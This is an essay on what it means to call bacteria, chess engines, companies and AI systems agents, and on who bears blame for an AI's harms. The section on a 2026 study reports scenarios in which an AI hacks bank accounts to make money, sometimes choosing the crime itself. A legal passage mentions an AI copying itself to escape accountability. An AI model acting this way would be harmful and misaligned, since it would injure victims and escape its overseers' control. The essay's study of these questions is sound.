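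Suppose a second copy of Stockfish, on an old phone, gave up the pawn in the same position. Both copies play to win, so that goal can't explain why they played different moves. The first copy was on a fast laptop, so in the same thinking time it searched far enough ahead to find the checkmate. If the laptop's copy crashes a move later, the reason may be that somebody set it to use more memory than the laptop has. The goal of winning can't explain the crash, because almost any legal move would have served that goal better.

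A bacterium turns in a random direction, and sugar affects only how long it keeps going before it turns again. The question of why a cell turned towards some sugar rather than away from it is therefore based on a mistake. The simplified cell tumbles with probability 0.4 on the way up the gradient and 0.5 on the way down, so the chance that a run lasts longer than two seconds is 0.6⁴, or 13%, going up and 0.5⁴, or 6%, going down.

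The goal of reaching more attractant therefore explains little about a single run. It explains much better why, after an hour, most of the cells are near the sugar rather than spread evenly. To explain why a motor reversed at one moment rather than a second later, we need to know how much CheY with a phosphate was near it, and even that gives only a probability. A goal also doesn't explain why a mutant without the protein CheZ tumbles almost constantly while its normal relatives mostly run, since both have receptors for the same attractants. The mutant tumbles more because it can't clear the phosphate from CheY quickly enough.

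Explaining one event at a company can require two goals, the company's and a manager's. Suppose a maker of pumps has a plant in Leeds that loses 3 million a year and one in Derby that earns 2 million. The board decides that Leeds will close in June, but it stays open until September. The company's pursuit of profit explains why it closed Leeds rather than Derby, but not why the closure was late, since the delay cost the company 750,000. The manager in charge would have lost a bonus of 60,000 if he had left before the end of August, so he kept finding reasons to wait.

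An analyst who explained everything by the company's goal might wrongly attribute closing in September to a commercial reason, such as a large order to finish. She would then miss the remedy, which is to change the terms of the manager's bonus.

### What biologists want from the concept

Okasha thinks people have two separate motives for calling organisms agents. Some want to say what distinguishes organisms from other biological things, such as organs, ecosystems and species. Others think that treating an organism as if it were an agent helps explain how natural selection shaped its behaviour.

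None of Okasha's four concepts of agent is enough to show what is distinctive about organisms. The computer scientists' concept comes closest, but the immune system and single cells in the body fit it too. Okasha thinks the missing feature is autonomy.

Calling an organism an agent can help explain its evolved behaviour even if it isn't really one. A mother rat may kill a malformed pup. We can say she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste effort on it. She may not know this at all, but the description still helps us see why selection favoured rats that do this over rats that feed every pup.

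The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner objects that Okasha pays too much attention to whether the concept of an agent describes organisms correctly and too little to whether it helps researchers make testable predictions. Gardner points out that all models are false in some respects. Biologists sometimes represent the number of rabbits in a population by a complex number, and nobody objects that its imaginary part doesn't correspond to any real rabbits. To work out the best form of a trait, a biologist has to specify who it is best for (the agent) and what counts as best (the goal), but she needn't assume that real organisms have reached the optimum.

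The *E. coli* cells that burst to release a toxin show how much this choice matters. If the goal is the cell's own survival, bursting is the worst thing it can do. Biologists usually use a broader goal that includes the offspring of relatives. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, selection favours helping relatives if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number its relatives gain, and r is how closely related they are, from 0 for no more than average to 1 for identical copies. If a cell gives up one offspring by bursting, and the death of its competitors leaves enough food for its identical relatives to have three more, then rb is 1 × 3 = 3. This is greater than c, which is 1, so natural selection favors bursting. If there are no competitors nearby, b is 0 and the cell's death doesn't help its relatives.

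A biologist could also treat the group of identical cells as the agent. The group loses one offspring and gains three, so bursting again brings a net benefit. Gardner holds that when the members of a group are genetically identical, the two descriptions always give the same prediction and are equally valid. He says the same about two descriptions of a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium, one treating the cell as an agent and the other treating it as part of the body's response.

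Gardner makes a good case that the concept helps with calculation, but this doesn't explain what is distinctive about organisms. Similarly, astronomers can predict very well by treating planets as points, but they don't learn from this how a planet differs from a moon.

### Useful for what?

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) calls something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A driver who sees a woman walking straight up to a crossing does better to assume that she wants to cross than to calculate where her leg movements will take her. By this definition, the same robot may be an agent while it is working and a piece of metal when somebody recycles it. If engineers gradually turn a simple mechanism into an intelligent robot, it does not suddenly become an agent, but describing it by its goals becomes more and more efficient.

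This fits the chess example, as long as we say whether the description is meant to explain the sacrifice or the crash.

Some useful descriptions are false. A fisherman who believes the sea is angry may stay home during storms and live longer. Korinek and Balwit mean usefulness for efficient prediction. This excludes the angry sea, because a weather forecast predicts storms better than any theory of the sea's moods.

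Ross (2002), in *Why people are atypical agents*, argues that philosophers should start their accounts of agency with simple systems that pursue goals through feedback, such as insects. They usually start with a competent adult and ask how closely other things resemble one. On Ross's view, people are agents only by extension, in the same sense as countries and corporations.

If "agent" means a system with consistent preferences, an ant is arguably more of an agent than a person. An ant wants much the same things all its life, whereas a person may buy cigarettes in the morning and throw them away in the evening. A corporate board that keeps switching between expansion, dividends and debt resembles the smoker. The chess engine Stockfish is closer to the ant because it has a fixed way of scoring positions.

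But people can also make promises, explain what they are doing, and answer for it afterwards. If insects are the model, these abilities look optional, although courts depend on them. Ross's order suits an economist studying choices better than a judge deciding whether somebody broke a contract.

People also judge corporations to be close to insects, though for a different reason. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* reports Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan's finding that people consider the average corporation about as similar to a person as an ant is. This judgment concerns how much a company resembles a human being, and someone who makes it may still think that the company pursues profit very effectively.

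### Why a company is a legal person

A court doesn't have to decide whether a company pursues goals before it enforces the company's lease. Dewey (1926) argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* that in law, "person" can simply mean anything that has rights and duties. He compared this to calling a wine dry, where the word has its own meaning and nobody objects that a liquid can't be dry.

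Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, describes lawyers' main theories of what a corporation is. On the aggregate theory, it is just a collection of people who have agreed to act as one. Others hold that it is a fiction or a grant of power by the state, and in 1819 the United States Supreme Court called it "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". Realists think that corporations develop interests and identities of their own. French, who located a company's intentions in its decision structure, went further and considered corporations moral persons.

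Dewey found that people had used both the theory that a group is a fiction and the theory that it is a real person for opposite purposes. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent IV held that a group of clergy was a fiction with neither a body nor a will, so nobody could excommunicate it. This didn't protect the clergy, because the punishment fell on every member instead. Modern companies gained more from being fictions, because they could cite this to escape some obligations, while their shareholders were numerous, constantly changing and hard to reach. Some people argued that trade unions were real persons so that courts could hold them liable, and others argued this to give unions more dignity and power.

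A company's legal status is poor evidence that it pursues goals. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but the river flows to the sea much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley, without pursuing a goal. Being an agent also doesn't entitle a company to every legal right. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman argues that regarding a corporation as a real entity doesn't explain why it should receive the protections that people have.

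Dewey suggested looking at the consequences of legal personhood rather than its essence. Having rights and duties changes how people and corporations behave, but not how trees and molecules behave. A large enough fine, for example, can change what a company does, but no fine can change how a tree grows or how Stockfish plays. Suppose a company could save 2 million by pouring acid into a river, with a 10% chance of getting caught. If it cared only about profit, it would pour the acid if the fine were 5 million, which would cost it 500,000 on average, but not if the fine were above 20 million.

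The fine might not deter a plant manager who gets a bonus this year for cutting costs and expects to work elsewhere by the time the regulator arrives. To change his mind, the company could hold back his bonus for five years, or the law could make him personally liable.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take a similar approach to AI systems. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. One of their precedents is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. They suggest something similar for an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. For this purpose, they think it matters less whether the system has goals than whether it is useful to treat it as if it did. They acknowledge that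 this could be difficult in practice, because the system might copy itself and carry on under a new identity.

### Companies that think but don't feel

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how people apply words for mental states to companies. Knobe and Prinz, in *Intuitions about consciousness*, found that people are fairly willing to say that a company intends to do something, but not that it consciously feels anything.

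One explanation is that a company has no humanlike body. To test this, Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a sorceress had given a mind. It could think, plan, make requests, and complain if people didn't carry them out properly. On a seven-point scale, people gave an average rating of 5.6 when asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, but 1.8 for a company called Acme. A chair doesn't look much like a person, so the lack of a humanlike body can't be the whole explanation.

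The philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery object that the chair and the company also differ in what they do. The chair complains when it doesn't get its way, much as a person would, which may be why people think it has feelings. To find out whether a company's physical make-up matters, researchers would need to compare the company with something that behaves the same way.

*The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions* (Jenkins, Dodell-Feder and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments on how people think about a group's mind. In one, people sometimes attributed a mental state to a group as a whole without attributing it to any of the members. In another, people had their brains scanned while they read about the mental states of individuals and groups, or predicted what those individuals and groups would do. Brain regions used for thinking about other minds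 were about as active for groups as for individuals. Plitt and two colleagues also compared brain responses to companies and individuals. The headline of the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Are Corporations People, Too?*, says that the brain seems to process companies as people.

These scans show something about how people think, but they do not show what companies are, since a reader may well use the same brain regions to work out what a fictional character like Hamlet will do next. The results do suggest that people take "the company wants to expand" as more than a figure of speech, because they seem to reason about the company much as they reason about a person.

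People also judge a company's intentions much as they judge an individual's, more readily calling harmful side effects intentional than helpful ones. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a new programme to make money and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had done so intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the programme was beneficial. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, found a similar asymmetry for groups, even when they made clear that they were asking about the group as a whole.

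This combination of intentions without feelings affects how people respond to companies. Rai and Diermeier (2015), in *Corporations are Cyborgs*, ran four experiments and found that companies aroused anger as villains but not sympathy as victims. The lack of sympathy was related to how much people thought a company could feel. Senior executives saw companies as more able to feel than other participants did, and so did people who read a description that made Google seem more human.

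After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, many people were furious with BP. The philosopher David Shoemaker uses such cases to describe a puzzle. A company seems to deserve blame, but angry blame doesn't seem to reach anything that could feel it. The psychologists Simone Tang and Kurt Gray found that people get more satisfaction from punishing an organisation when they think of its chief executive, who can obviously feel bad.

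Most of these studies used profit-seeking companies, and Tang and Gray showed that the type of organisation affects the results. When they described organisations with emotional members and aims, people attributed as much experience to the organisation as to a person. So people don't think that groups in general are incapable of feeling, and the typical corporation may just be an especially unemotional example.

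Evidence that a company pursues profit isn't evidence that it can suffer. If it loses a lawsuit, its employees may lose their jobs and its owners may lose their savings, so someone who wants to prevent suffering should look at what happens to those people.

### Who is to blame when an AI robs a bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with people in Britain and the United States. In the basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much blame each deserved.

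In their second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions. The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, or only to make money, or the AI came up with both the goal and the method itself. The average ratings for blame were:

| Who chose what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 50 | 74 |
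| The AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Participants' responses differed greatly depending on whether the AI had chosen to commit the crime. When it had, also choosing the goal of seeking money made almost no further difference. This is surprising if people think of an agent mainly as something with goals of its own.

The next experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI told a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. When the human hacked the accounts on the AI's orders, the rating was 87, compared with 47 for an AI acting on a human's orders. Participants may have thought that an AI has less freedom to refuse.

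Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the scenario. In one version, the company released the AI to beat its competitors even though its security tests had shown that the AI could attack banks. Participants rated the developer about 78 for both causing the losses and deserving blame. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the human user but left those of the AI largely unchanged.

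In the last experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, participants gave her an average blame score of 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI system. She did the same thing in both stories, so describing the AI as two parts seems to have reduced her share of the responsibility. However, the score of 50 came from an earlier experiment whose participants were about eight years younger on average, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

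The experiments varied what the AI did or how the story divided it up. They didn't compare stories that differed only in whether the AI was called an agent, so they can't show how much the word itself affects blame. People rating an invented story may also judge differently from a jury that has heard evidence for a week.

### Does blaming the machine excuse its makers?

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that companies benefit if the public thinks of their products as agents, because blame for harm can shift from the company to the model. They warn against "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability by attributing an action to its AI agent. They see agency as something people grant one another in social life, rather than something a system has a certain amount of inside it, and they think granting it involves holding the agent accountable. They examined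 six definitions from AI research in the mid-1990s, and only one included any kind of accountability.

Their definition suits arguments about responsibility but would fit biology poorly. Bacteria climb gradients even though nobody holds them accountable for it. The worry about blame doesn't depend on the definition, though, because a company could use the word "agent" to distract people from its own decisions even if its product really pursues goals.

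The experiments partly support this worry. Participants blamed the user much less when the AI had chosen the crime, but that may be fair, since asking for money is less bad than asking for a robbery. Participants did not excuse the developer, even when they also considered the AI an important cause.

Legal liability raises a more serious problem. Chesterman warns that if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage it caused. Victims would then get nothing if the car had no assets. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none should do so at present.

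Treating a corporation as an agent doesn't have to shift responsibility away from the people who act for it. An employee who carelessly injures somebody at work is often liable, and so is the company. The victim can usually claim the full damages from either of them, but can't collect twice. The company's liability gives the victim a better chance of getting paid. Shareholders usually lose no more than they invested because the law limits their liability, not because the company has goals.

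Letting the company off doesn't always lead to a better search for guilty individuals. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The man who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because English law then required them to prove that someone senior enough in the company was guilty.

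Pettit uses this disaster to argue that we should hold companies responsible as well as their members. If only individuals could be responsible, people could organise a business so that it did harm without anyone in it being seriously at fault. Since 2008, UK courts have been able to convict a company of manslaughter because of how its senior managers ran it, and prosecutors can still charge individuals under the ordinary law.

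Calling something an agent therefore frees people from liability only if the law holds it liable instead of them. The manufacturer in Chesterman's example wants the car to be liable in its place. Making both liable would remove that advantage, though it would help the victims only if the manufacturer or the car had the money to compensate them.

Someone dealing with a bacterium, a chess engine or a company may want to do several different things, and each calls for its own description:

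| What somebody wants to do | Description that serves it best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the outcome | An agent with a goal and certain abilities | A strong engine will probably beat a weak player, whichever moves it chooses |
| Repair a fault | Parts and what they are for, or their physical condition | The engine crashed because it ran out of memory |
| Change incentives | The goals of everyone who could respond | A fine affects the company, and a delayed bonus affects the manager |
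| Assign liability | Legal duties, and who decided or failed to prevent what | A court can hold both the company and its careless employee liable |
| Protect welfare | Who can suffer or benefit, whether or not they are pursuing a goal | Closing the Leeds plant harms the people who lose their jobs |
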